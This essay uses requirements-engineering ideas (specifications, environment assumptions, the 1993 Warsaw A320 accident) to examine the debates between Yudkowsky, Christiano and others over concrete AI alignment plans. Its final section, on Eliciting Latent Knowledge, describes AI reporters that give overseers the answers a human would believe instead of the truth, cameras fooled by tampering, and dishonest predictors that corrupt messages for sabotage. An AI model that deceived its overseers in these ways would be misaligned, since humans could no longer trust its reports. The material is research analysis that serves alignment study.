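# What counts as a concrete specification of an AI safety plan

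## What a specification is and what it leaves out

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Kaindl and Ferdigg, in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, describe the underlying worry that even a benevolent superhuman system could do serious harm if its goals did not exactly match human ones, or if nobody could specify its objective precisely. Many people have proposed plans for making advanced AI safe, and many of them have been asked what the system takes in, what it puts out, and how anyone would check.

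Asking for more detail about a plan sometimes shows that the plan has no content. At other times, the request is for details the plan doesn't depend on, and people stop discussing whether the plan would work. Most of the vocabulary needed to distinguish these cases comes from software engineers, who developed it decades ago for lifts, telephones and aircraft. The central term is "specification", which means a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough for someone other than its author to tell whether the system has met it.

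### Preconditions and postconditions

A textbook specification has two parts. A precondition is a claim about the input that must be true before the program runs. A postcondition is a claim that the program must make true by the time it finishes. The pair works like a contract in which the caller is responsible for the precondition and the programmer for the postcondition. If the caller breaks the precondition, the programmer no longer has to ensure the postcondition.

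A first attempt at specifying a program that sorts numbers might have the precondition that the input is a finite list of numbers and the postcondition that the output is in ascending order. Given [3, 1, 2], the program should return [1, 2, 3], which meets the postcondition. But an empty list also meets it, since it has no two items that could be out of order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list therefore meets the postcondition on every input, and so does a program that always returns [7].

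The specification has to add that the output rearranges the input, and even that takes some care. "The output contains the same numbers as the input" lets through [1, 1, 2, 3], which has an extra 1 but no new number. The version that works is about counting. Write *in* for the input list, *out* for the output list, and count(*v*, *L*) for the number of times the value *v* occurs in the list *L*. Then the postcondition is:

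- for all positions *i* < *j* in the output, *out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*j*];
- for every value *v*, count(*v*, *out*) = count(*v*, *in*).

For the input [3, 1, 2], exactly one list passes both tests.

This is an input-output specification. It fixes which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, but not how the program produces them. A program that generates every possible ordering of the list until it finds an ascending one satisfies it just as well as a good sorting algorithm does. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orderings, and going through them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. If it matters that the program is fast, or that it finishes at all, the specification has to include that requirement. In the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969, which underlies much of this style of reasoning, a program that runs forever violates no postcondition, because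 it never reaches the point where the postcondition applies.

A stranger can easily check a single answer against the sorting specification. Showing that the program sorts every input correctly is harder and requires a proof, which a computer can check. Sorting is an unusually easy case because the specification describes exactly what the person asking for a sorted list wants, and meeting it doesn't depend on anything outside the computer.

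### The machine and the world

Most software has to bring about something outside the computer, and the contract between caller and programmer is not enough to specify that. In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which has shaped how the field talks about this problem. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had sorted out some more basic questions, including what it means to refine a requirement, that is, to turn it step by step into a specification.

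Their answer separates three kinds of statement. The requirement, *R*, is the effect that the customer wants in the world. The specification, *S*, is the behaviour wanted from the machine, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. The third kind, *K*, consists of claims about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Zave and Jackson call these domain knowledge. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students based on their paper, also allows "domain assumption". Environment assumption is the safer name, since calling a claim knowledge does not make it true. The three fit together when the requirement follows from the other two:

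*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who grants *S* and *K* can deduce *R* without learning anything more about the world.

Jackson (1997) uses a lift as an example in *The meaning of requirements*. The requirement is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The control program can't detect or move the car directly, but it can switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. A few facts about the equipment connect those signals to the car. These are the environment assumptions, which Jackson writes as *E*. With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds, and it can only travel vertically from one floor to the next. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor cuts out, the car coasts up another 8 inches.

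The specification can require the elevator's control program to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the right floor, and switch it off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car then coasts 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch low, which nobody will notice. If wear in the machinery stretches the coasting distance to 14 inches, the program still meets its specification exactly, but the car stops almost six inches too high.

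Jackson also gives a requirement that no program could satisfy. If a passenger asks for the fifth floor but gets out at the third, the lift should cancel the request. The rule is easy to formalise, but ordinary buttons and floor sensors don't detect who pressed which button or who has left, so no specification written in terms of those signals can achieve it unless someone changes the lift. A demand for inputs and outputs can fail in the same way, because the desired effect may depend on something that never reaches the machine's inputs.

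### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. Software engineers have taught the case ever since, because the braking software did what its designers had specified. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a standard textbook, states that there were no errors in the control system.

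An airliner slows down after landing by three means. Spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, swing up and destroy the remaining lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The wheel brakes do the rest. Reverse thrust in the air can be catastrophic, so the designers had to keep it locked until the aircraft was on the ground, and "on the ground" is not something a computer can read off a wire. They chose substitutes. The Polish investigators set these out in their report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) has put online in transcription:

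- The spoilers, once the crew has selected them, extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears have compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers have compressed. Wheel speed does not count.
- The wheel brakes depend on wheel speed alone. One part of the report gives the threshold as 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer works out, another as 72 knots.

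The crew had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind along the flight path, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also had a tailwind well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and they landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind. The right main gear touched the runway 770 metres past its start. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of wet runway left. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes took about another four seconds to engage. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

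The aircraft failed the test for having landed, even with its wheels on the runway, because the load condition and the wheel-speed condition both failed, for different physical reasons that happened to coincide. The aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman reconstructed the physics from the official data in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He calculates that when the nose wheel came down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, and compressing both main shock absorbers takes about 12.5. Even a perfectly level touchdown would have left the load condition unmet for about four seconds. There was also about 3 mm of water on the runway, and the tyres skated on it without spinning up to speed.

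In Zave and Jackson's terms, the case for the reversers looks like this:

- *R*: the crew can use reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- *S*: the reversers deploy on command if and only if both main shock absorbers have compressed.
- *K*: both main shock absorbers have compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.

Put *K* into *S* and *R* drops out in one step. Nothing is wrong with the deduction, and *S* held throughout the accident. *K* makes two claims. "If the shock absorbers have compressed, the aircraft is on the ground" was true at Warsaw, and it is the half that prevents reverse thrust in flight. "If the aircraft is on the ground, the shock absorbers have compressed" was false for nine seconds. (That is, if one main gear on the runway counts as being on the ground. Whoever wrote the logic had to settle that too.)

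Teaching versions tend to get *K* slightly wrong. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers may have implicitly assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. *Gathering Requirements*, a 2023 set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, applies a similar assumption to the reversers. According to the Polish investigators, the reversers depended on load, not wheel speed. An engineer who corrected only the assumption about turning wheels would have left the reversers locked because of the assumption about load. The published specification was exact, but people still had to reconstruct the assumption behind it, and they came up with different ones.

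Part of *K* was an assumption about how pilots would fly the approach. Leyman estimates that the logic works at speeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20 knots, which left a margin of 3 in gusty weather, while Airbus's manual allowed 15, which left 8. This flight came in about 29 knots above the normal speed. So the safety of a rule about shock absorbers depended on what an airline told its pilots to do in bad weather. Van Lamsweerde calls this sort of assumption an expectation, and distinguishes it from facts of nature because somebody may have to act to make it hold, for instance by writing a procedure and getting people to follow it. Leyman heard informally that Lufthansa had recommended less than full flap in extreme weather, which changes *K*, and that Airbus had added logic to shed some of the lift at touchdown, which changes *S*.

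It is unclear how much of the accident was due to the false assumption. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the braking system's design as an influence on those decisions. In Leyman's model, removing only the delay stops the aircraft after 2,745 metres, 55 metres before the end of the runway. (The figure of 2,510 metres in his discussion also assumes no aquaplaning.) But keeping to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual would have stopped it after 2,225 metres, and a runway without aquaplaning would have stopped it after about 2,350. Leyman thinks it pointless to pick out one cause, and given those numbers he is right. Warsaw shows that a system can meet an exact, published, testable specification and still fail to do what its owners wanted when they most wanted it, though it does not show that the specification caused the two deaths.

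### Four things a critic might be asking for

Suppose that, while Airbus was still designing the A320, a critic had told the engineers to be concrete about how it would stop. They could have handed over any of the following:

1. The requirement. Reverse thrust should be available on the ground and never in the air.
2. The input-output behaviour: 6,300 kg on each main gear, 72 knots of wheel speed, and what unlocks when. This is the most precise item on the list. A critic could test it on a bench and go home satisfied, having learned nothing about what would happen at Warsaw.
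3. The environment assumptions. How much weight does a landed aircraft put on each leg, at what speed, in what wind, on how much water?
4. The argument that joins them, which shows that the requirement follows from the behaviour and the assumptions. Van Lamsweerde calls this a satisfaction argument. He adds a condition that is easy to forget, which is that the assumptions must be consistent with one another. From a contradiction anyone can deduce anything, including that the aircraft is safe.

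"Be concrete" can mean any of these, and people who say it often don't specify which. A plan can be very concrete in one sense and not at all concrete in another.

The differences are wider for AI. Suppose a company wants its language model never to help anyone make a chemical weapon. This requirement is clear enough. The company trains the model to refuse, using an automatic process that adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers over many examples until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the refusing behaviour line by line, as a programmer would for a lift. The company then publishes an input-output specification stating that the model declines each of 5,000 listed prompts. An outsider with access to the model can check this in an afternoon.

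Refusing the listed prompts supports the requirement only if those prompts resemble what an attacker would type, if an attacker cannot split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, and if nobody steals the model and trains the refusals away. These are all environment assumptions, and the hard questions about the plan are about them. The problem in Jackson's example of the departing passenger also applies here. A farmer and a poisoner can ask about a pesticide in the same words, and if their purpose never appears in the input, no rule that maps prompts to answers can tell the two apart. The company could check who its users are, but that would change the system's inputs, and therefore the specification.

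With trained systems, it can also be hard to say what belongs in the specification and what belongs in the assumptions. For software that keeps a car in its lane, the specification proposed in Carnegie Mellon University's slides includes the requirement that the lane detector "accurately identifies lane markings in the input image". Jackson would hardly accept this, because he wants a specification to mention only events and states at the boundary of the machine, and whether a patch of pixels is a lane marking is a judgement about a road. Checking the detector against this requirement also takes people to label the images, and the accuracy of their labels then becomes another assumption. The difficulty arises because developers turn to training largely when they cannot write the rule down.

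The machine itself can also make assumptions out of date. Jackson insists that assumptions must describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and he notes that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. The Carnegie Mellon slides add that an adversary may deliberately violate an assumption, or the system may repeatedly act on its surroundings until they no longer match what its designers had in mind. A widely used AI system might change people's behaviour much more than a lift does, so a plan that relies on people checking the system's work depends on how they will check it once they are used to the system.

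Van Lamsweerde describes a method called obstacle analysis for finding bad assumptions before they do damage. An analyst denies an assumption and asks what would make the denial true. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to set off. Starting the air conditioning could also speed up the engine, so on a hot day the car may release its handbrake when no one wants to move. Finding this obstacle doesn't require a complete specification of the car. A critic who identifies one such obstacle has often contributed more than a critic who asks for a fuller table of inputs and outputs.

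When engineers write down the fourth item and attach supporting evidence, they produce a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Reviewers can then check what supports each claim.

Critics nevertheless tend to focus on the second item, and Jackson's account suggests why. The boundary of a computer is the one part of the environment that engineers have already made exact. He points out that people may argue over whether one car hit another, but not over whether somebody hit a particular key on a keyboard, because the keyboard's makers designed it to leave no doubt. He therefore finds it reasonable to demand formality in a specification. Requirements are about the rest of the world, which no one has made exact, and there he considers informality a fundamental difficulty. Even "flight" is hard to define in software for an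 airline, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can have two legs with different planes. He advises building requirements out of the few terms that people can recognise reliably and defining everything else from those. It is much less clear whether anyone can do this for "honest" or "under human control" than for "flight".

A stricter critic may hold that a word without a test has no meaning at all. The physicist Percy Bridgman, influenced by Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, took roughly this position in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it, a view known as operationalism. Philosophers soon found problems with it. If the operations are the concept, then length by measuring rod and length by light signal are strictly speaking two concepts, as Bridgman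 accepted, and it is hard to explain why they should agree. Nor can anyone say that a measurement is wrong, or that a new instrument measures the same thing better, since there is nothing further to measure. And many scientific concepts get part of their meaning from their place in a theory, so no fixed list of procedures fully defines them. The A320 is a good example of the problem with calling a measurement wrong. If "landed" simply meant a load of 6,300 kg on each main gear, then the aircraft had not landed until the left gear came down, and the braking logic was correct, even though the pilots had already been trying to brake for several seconds. The designers had a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a property the system cannot measure directly. A critic can fairly ask which proxy a plan uses, and when it would differ from the property it stands for, without believing that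 the two are the same.

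## Yudkowsky's question "What do you want the system to do?" and Christiano's reply

A 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI alignment, gives a listener's paraphrase of a conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky and a junior researcher it calls Bob. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. He agreed to the post's publication but said that a lot of the conversation had not come through well or accurately, so the post is better evidence of what he asked than of why.

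Bob proposed a training scheme that assumed somebody had already solved outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that captures what the developers want. The scheme was meant to solve inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to actually pursue that objective. Developers would first build a human-level "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and then have it build an agent, an AI that acts. Yudkowsky interrupted to ask what Bob wanted the system to do, and Bob went back to describing the training. Yudkowsky told him to leave out the mechanics and asked again, but Bob could say only that the system shouldn't kill us and should be aligned with our values. Yudkowsky compared Bob to a start-up founder who is excited about his database and can't name a customer.

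In Zave and Jackson's terms, Bob had given a requirement, an effect he wanted in the world. Yudkowsky wanted to know what the system would do to produce that effect. A description of the system's job would probably have satisfied him, and nothing in the write-up suggests that he wanted a table of inputs and outputs.

### Strong when called useless, weak when called dangerous

The best case for the question is in a comment under the post by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, who listed faults that Yudkowsky keeps finding in alignment plans. The main one is that plans leave unclear how powerful the system is meant to be. Someone proposes a safe AI without saying what it is for, then pictures a very capable system when a critic objects that the safety measures would make it useless, and a modest one when a critic objects that it would be too dangerous. Both answers may be sincere,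 but they don't show that any single system could meet both objections.

The slip is easier to see in symbols. Let *c* be how capable the system is. Suppose that it is useful only if *c* is at least *u*, and that its developers can keep it safe only if *c* is at most *s*. The plan can work if one level of capability passes both tests:

- there is a *c* such that *u* ≤ *c* ≤ *s*.

A vague plan establishes only this:

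- there is a *c*₁ such that *u* ≤ *c*₁, and there is a *c*₂ such that *c*₂ ≤ *s*.

Almost any plan meets the weaker condition, including one where *u* is far above *s* and nothing could work. Naming a task fixes *u*, and people can then argue about whether *s* is high enough. (Capability isn't really a single number, and a good safety method raises *s*. Neither point rescues a plan whose author never says which *c* he means.)

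Bensinger's example is a 2018 dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Christiano thought a precise statement of human goals would be incredibly complicated, so he looked for a repeatable step that turns a weak system into a better one. Developers start with a model that imitates a person working for a short time. In a step called amplification, they have many copies work on a question together, each on its own piece, so that the group does better than one copy could. They then train a new model to imitate the group, build a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. If each round adds capability without adding bad aims, the final system is very capable and aligned.

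Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, wrote that he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the scheme work. Christiano had partly answered each of Yudkowsky's earlier objections, but Yudkowsky thought the answers made other difficulties worse. He also warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the plan, so he went through the possible settings, beginning with how exact the imitation had to be.

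Yudkowsky sees the appeal of exact imitation. Developers normally train a system on whatever they can check, and it is much easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than that it does nothing else, such as sending out phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. An exact copy of a decent person would have only the properties that person already has. But copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar can't tell from his. So developers would need an extremely powerful AI, not yet aligned, before they could start using the method meant to produce an aligned one.

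Looser imitation avoids that problem, but whether to trust the copy then depends on the kind of errors it makes. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except 5 IQ points dumber. But a copy that merely passes for human could be doing anything a human inspector would miss.

Yudkowsky had a similar worry about how long each simulated worker runs. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month, so each worker would run for only a day. As he understood it, the workers were also supposed to be less intelligent than an average human. He wasn't sure that a group of such workers would ever invent the wheel. If the group did become brilliant, it might do so by following steps that none of its members understood, and then their good intentions would not control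 what the group did.

One version of the scheme trained a million AI predictors of human behaviour and threw out the dishonest ones by testing them against real people. Yudkowsky tried to work out the cost. Suppose that the group sends a quadrillion messages and that corrupting a billion of them is enough for sabotage. A dishonest predictor then has to move only a millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones, so each test lowers its standing by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. A million tests lower it by

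(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37.

Seven million tests give odds of about 1,100 to 1 against it. With a million predictors, some would get lucky, so he thought 14 million tests were necessary. Each test is a person thinking for a day, so 14 million tests would take about 38,000 years of human thought.

In replies printed between the objections, Christiano accepted most of them as legitimate difficulties but said he had not been relying on exact imitation. The million predictors were one of three techniques he had mentioned when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could possibly solve the problem, and he had since become pessimistic about that one. He now favoured a smarter AI overseer with access to the weaker system's internal workings, along with methods for finding the situations where the weaker system would behave worst. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely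 convinced that he was doomed. He thanked Yudkowsky for giving him the benefit of the doubt, which had so often meant having to argue "against disjunctions".

This mostly supports Bensinger. A few sentences from Christiano settled whole branches of the critique, and a definite version of the scheme at the start would have saved much of the work. But the missing details were how exact the imitation was, how long the workers ran and how many predictors there were, and these are the kind of mechanics Yudkowsky told Bob to leave out. Asking what the system was for would have established only how capable the finished system had to be. Yudkowsky supplied that requirement himself. He wanted reason to believe that the system could perform a "pivotal act" before he took a practical interest in the scheme.

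### The pivotal act and the year 1800

A pivotal act is a use of AI drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he doesn't propose doing, is a system that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. One commenter under the 2022 post explained what seems to be the reasoning behind the question. A single AI might gain enormous power over the rest of the world very quickly, so somebody has to prevent any unaligned AI from doing so. A safe AI matters only if it can help with that, so anyone who designs one should know how it will help. MIRI advised developers to pick the pivotal act that needs the least capability, because each increase in the system's power makes it more dangerous.

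The premise is easy to overlook because Yudkowsky otherwise asks for so little. In *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, he writes that he no longer cares how a proposal works, as long as there is good reason to believe that a "pivotally useful" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most things) will not kill literally everyone. Only the word "pivotally" in this requirement refers to his strategy.

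Christiano rejected that strategy in a comment under the post. He said that he and Yudkowsky often disagreed about this, and that Yudkowsky seemed to find his view either perplexing or obviously misguided. He expects aligned AI to do such a wide range of work that he can't name a single job for it. Someone in 1800 could not have described the world of 2000 in the way Yudkowsky wants people to describe a world with aligned AI. When another commenter pressed him for an example, he said that future AI could automate his own job and the jobs of people who make AI more powerful. He did not claim that it would help alignment more. He thought it was a valid answer to want AI that speeds up good developments at the same rate as it speeds up dangerous technology.

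For this to work, alignment has to be "competitive", meaning aligned systems are about as capable as unaligned ones. Christiano suspected the real disagreement was over whether anyone could achieve that. If so, he said, Yudkowsky should complain about competitiveness and stop speculating about what a pivotal act would require.

Bensinger replied that competitiveness was not the main issue. Even if aligned systems were exactly as powerful as unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, an attacker might have the advantage over a defender, and somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act immediately. Christiano thought calendar years were the wrong measure. If machines do most of the thinking, he said, five years might contain "many subjective millennia" of it, and people today need not solve the problems of such a distant world. Even if that world needed strong international coordination,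 he saw no good case for getting it through a single act. He particularly doubted that it would come from an AI lab taking over the world rather than from gradual politics or conflict between states. He complained that no one had argued for this, and another commenter replied that he hadn't argued for the opposite either. Christiano accepted that parts of his comment only expressed frustration. The commenters did not settle the strategic question.

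The comparison with 1800 is a good answer to someone who demands a forecast, but a weaker one to someone who asks for a single job the system should do. A mine owner who bought a steam engine in 1800 could not have foreseen the railways, but he could say how much water he wanted out of the mine, and his engineer could say how much pressure the boiler would stand. That is enough to compare *u* with *s* for one engine. People also survived burst boilers and could build better ones. Yudkowsky doubts that people would survive the failure of a superhuman AI, and a comparison with steam engines cannot show that he is wrong.

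Christiano partly agrees, conceding that people sometimes tell abstract stories they can't make concrete and that this is a real fault. Naming a wide range of work is a fair answer if the person can pick one item and fill in the details when asked. Christiano could do this with his own job, but Bob could not do it in the write-up.

### What people do after they log in

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, used an analogy to defend work without a stated purpose. Alice has an idea for better passwords based on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. It lets a computer check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it. A sceptic asks what she wants the system to do, and she says she wants people to be able to prove who they are more securely. He asks whether they will then do good things or bad things. Alice doesn't know, but thinks the world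 is probably a better place if people can prove who they are more securely. Xu finds her answer perfectly reasonable.

A commenter called Viliam answered that a login system has no duty to bring about good outcomes, whereas for alignment that is "kinda the point". Whether it is depends on how alignment is defined. An AI aligned only with its users' intentions can carry out bad ones, and preventing that is a separate job. Viliam also asked whether the problem splits into aligning an AI with any given set of values and specifying which values those should be. The person he was replying to was more interested in AI that accepts correction, and wanted people to work out values later through democratic politics. Xu's analogy works fairly well on either view. It fails for a plan in which the AI works out for itself what it ought to do, because no user takes over once the technical part is finished.

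The analogy also supports part of Yudkowsky's position. Alice can say what her system does even though she can't say what users will do. "Nobody gets in without the password, even after stealing the stored file" is a specification that a stranger can try to break. Xu's own example from AI is work on preventing mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that have become optimisers with aims of their own. Preventing them is a reasonable goal for one component of a plan, although it is far harder to test than a password check. A researcher who works on a component should be able to say what it does, but can leave the question of how the world turns out to others.

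Another commenter gave a short history of password security. Engineers began with plain passwords, then started storing them in scrambled form after administrators had read the password files and misused them. They required complicated passwords because attackers had drawn up tables for reversing the scrambling. Later they added a second check by text message, then moved it to phone apps because criminals were redirecting the messages. Academics and others had already developed the ideas behind each fix, but engineers applied them only once the need was clear. This is good evidence for doing research before anyone has a use for it. But the engineers also learned from break-ins, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree, among other things, about whether AI developers will have the same opportunity.

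### Cannonballs and steering fins

Some readers found the question odd coming from Yudkowsky, who had written a defence of research with no foreseeable application. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue published by MIRI in 2018, is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, is trying to work out how to fire an imaginary cannonball around a perfectly spherical, airless Earth so that it never comes down. Alfonso can't see the point, since nobody is going to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth tells him several times that he is assuming too direct a connection between her mathematics and future rockets. She has no customer for the work and is doing it to become less confused. She admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions will matter.

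Bensinger explained that a research direction and a plan have to meet different standards. MIRI had no idea how to do alignment, so it tinkered in the hope that new theory would make the next step clearer, while Bob was proposing a way to design and align an actual AGI.

The end of MIRI's dialogue supports this distinction. Alfonso stops asking about Beth's research and proposes a rocket with steering fins. When Beth asks him to sketch its trajectory, he says it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She asks for a bit more detail, and then for the path that a simplified version would take. She wants an answer "sufficiently determined in its meaning" that he can't say he meant something else whenever anyone points out a flaw, but she doesn't require a proof. Bensinger made a similar complaint about strong and weak readings four years later.

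Alfonso can say where his rocket should go but has no route there, whereas Bob had a route but no destination. Both lack the satisfaction argument that connects a route to its destination.

It isn't clear that Bob deserved the question. The reader who had raised the apparent tension replied to Bensinger that Bob's opening, which supposes that someone has solved half the problem, sounded more like brainstorming than a proposal. If so, the question came too early by Bensinger's own distinction, but we can't tell from a paraphrase whether Bob was brainstorming. Another commenter thought that even people who only want to understand how these systems work should keep several possible uses in mind, which seems sensible and takes little effort.

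Beth also makes a stronger claim, which is harder to accept. She gives an idea roughly a 0% chance of reaching the Moon if it sounds plausible and nobody has convincingly explained how it would fail, and might go up to about 85% if it seems extremely solid. Her only support for these figures is that rocketry is unusually hard. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that solid theory would not have been enough, because the real Moon programme also had to solve a host of other problems, many of them at least as difficult.

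Yudkowsky was gentler with Christiano in 2018. He ended his critique by saying that he could not point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI either. He thought it odd to expect anyone to have a nearly workable scheme yet. He thought a sane researcher has ideas that address some of the problems and a map that clearly marks the big unsolved areas. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

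### The question without the pivotal act

If Christiano is right about strategy, nobody has to name a single decisive task or look for the least powerful AI that could perform it. Much of the rest of the demand doesn't depend on strategy. A plan still has to work at one level of capability, whatever the AI is for.

The same is true of another fault on Bensinger's list. Some proposers don't say whether they want a limited AI that does set tasks and accepts correction, or one that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. These two kinds of AI have different problems, and a proposer who never chooses between them can always avoid the problems of one by thinking of the other instead.

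The last two faults on the list depend more on Yudkowsky's picture of the future. He objects to plans in which the AI does a lot of especially dangerous thinking, such as reasoning about human minds, when a narrower task would not require it. But if AI is going to teach, negotiate and manage people, some of that reasoning is part of the work. He also objects that many plans would take too long. Whether they would depends on how much time there is, and a planner who expects more time than Yudkowsky does should say how much and why.

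Giving up the pivotal act doesn't necessarily make the test easier. The pivotal act sets *u* in Yudkowsky's version, while in Christiano's the competition sets it, so *u* rises whenever somebody builds a better unaligned system. In 2018 Yudkowsky was willing to consider a scheme that made AI about 20 times slower. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

Developers can also define success without naming a task. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* offers a definition under which developers could succeed without giving their AI human values, as long as they kept control of superintelligent systems and got the work they wanted from them. Such a definition states what a plan must achieve, but the developers would still have to say how capable a system they could control.

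Yudkowsky later asked for plans without insisting on his own strategy. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which Bensinger wrote up for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, praises OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment. OpenAI planned to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Both men disagreed with this approach, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They would accept a plan that branched on crucial uncertainties. That is compatible with the complaint about vagueness, as long as each branch has its own *c* and the author doesn't switch branches in the middle of an objection.

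## Soares, Christiano and the demand that critics give concrete counterexamples

Soares, who joined Yudkowsky in asking AI companies for their plans, also criticised plans that researchers had already published, including Christiano's. Christiano in turn told Soares to be concrete. By then Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit whose researchers spend much of their time inventing cases where their own ideas fail.

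### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so much machinery that no person can follow everything the AI does with it. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge the predicted videos, developers train a model to predict those judgements, and the AI uses that model to search for actions whose video would look good.

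Some actions lead to a video showing the diamond in place because it is safe, while others lead to the same video because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to work out what the camera will show, but the tampering isn't visible in the video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

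An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train it on situations where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it still answers honestly in harder ones. Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal calculations represent about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

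| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the camera picture and takes it | The diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

Developers can train on cases like the theft in full view, but not on cases like the faked picture, because the people who write the labels would see a diamond and answer yes.

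Write *z* for the predictor's internal state, video(*z*) for the video it predicts, and *y*ᵢ for the label on training example *i*. If *T* is the direct translator and *H* the human simulator, then for every training example

*T*(*z*ᵢ) = *H*(video(*z*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ.

Any score that depends only on the answers and the labels is therefore the same for both reporters. (If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.) The labelled examples are an input-output specification, and both reporters meet it. Christiano and colleagues did not know which reporter the training would produce. That depends on something else, such as which is simpler.

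The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that tried to use the difference. If two worlds produce identical footage but only one contains the diamond, the human simulator must answer the same in both, so developers could reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. But a dishonest reporter could presumably earn that reward by letting some irrelevant detail of *z* change its answers.

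### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues treat the research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it might fail. The builder says what an honest reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can then ask for more details and look for inconsistencies in the breaker's story. If the story holds up, the builder needs a new strategy.

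The breaker can describe an unlikely situation. In the vault example, the breaker assumes that the AI and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Real systems are much messier, but an AI could work this way, and a failure here counts because the builder wants a strategy that works in the worst case. The breaker must still argue that the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. The breaker can therefore use a case where the diamond is missing, but not a borderline case of tampering.

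In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then write the labels. Suppose people can think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the operator exploits number 9. Someone watching might check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets the answer wrong and loses points. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all hundred. It scores perfectly in training but fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

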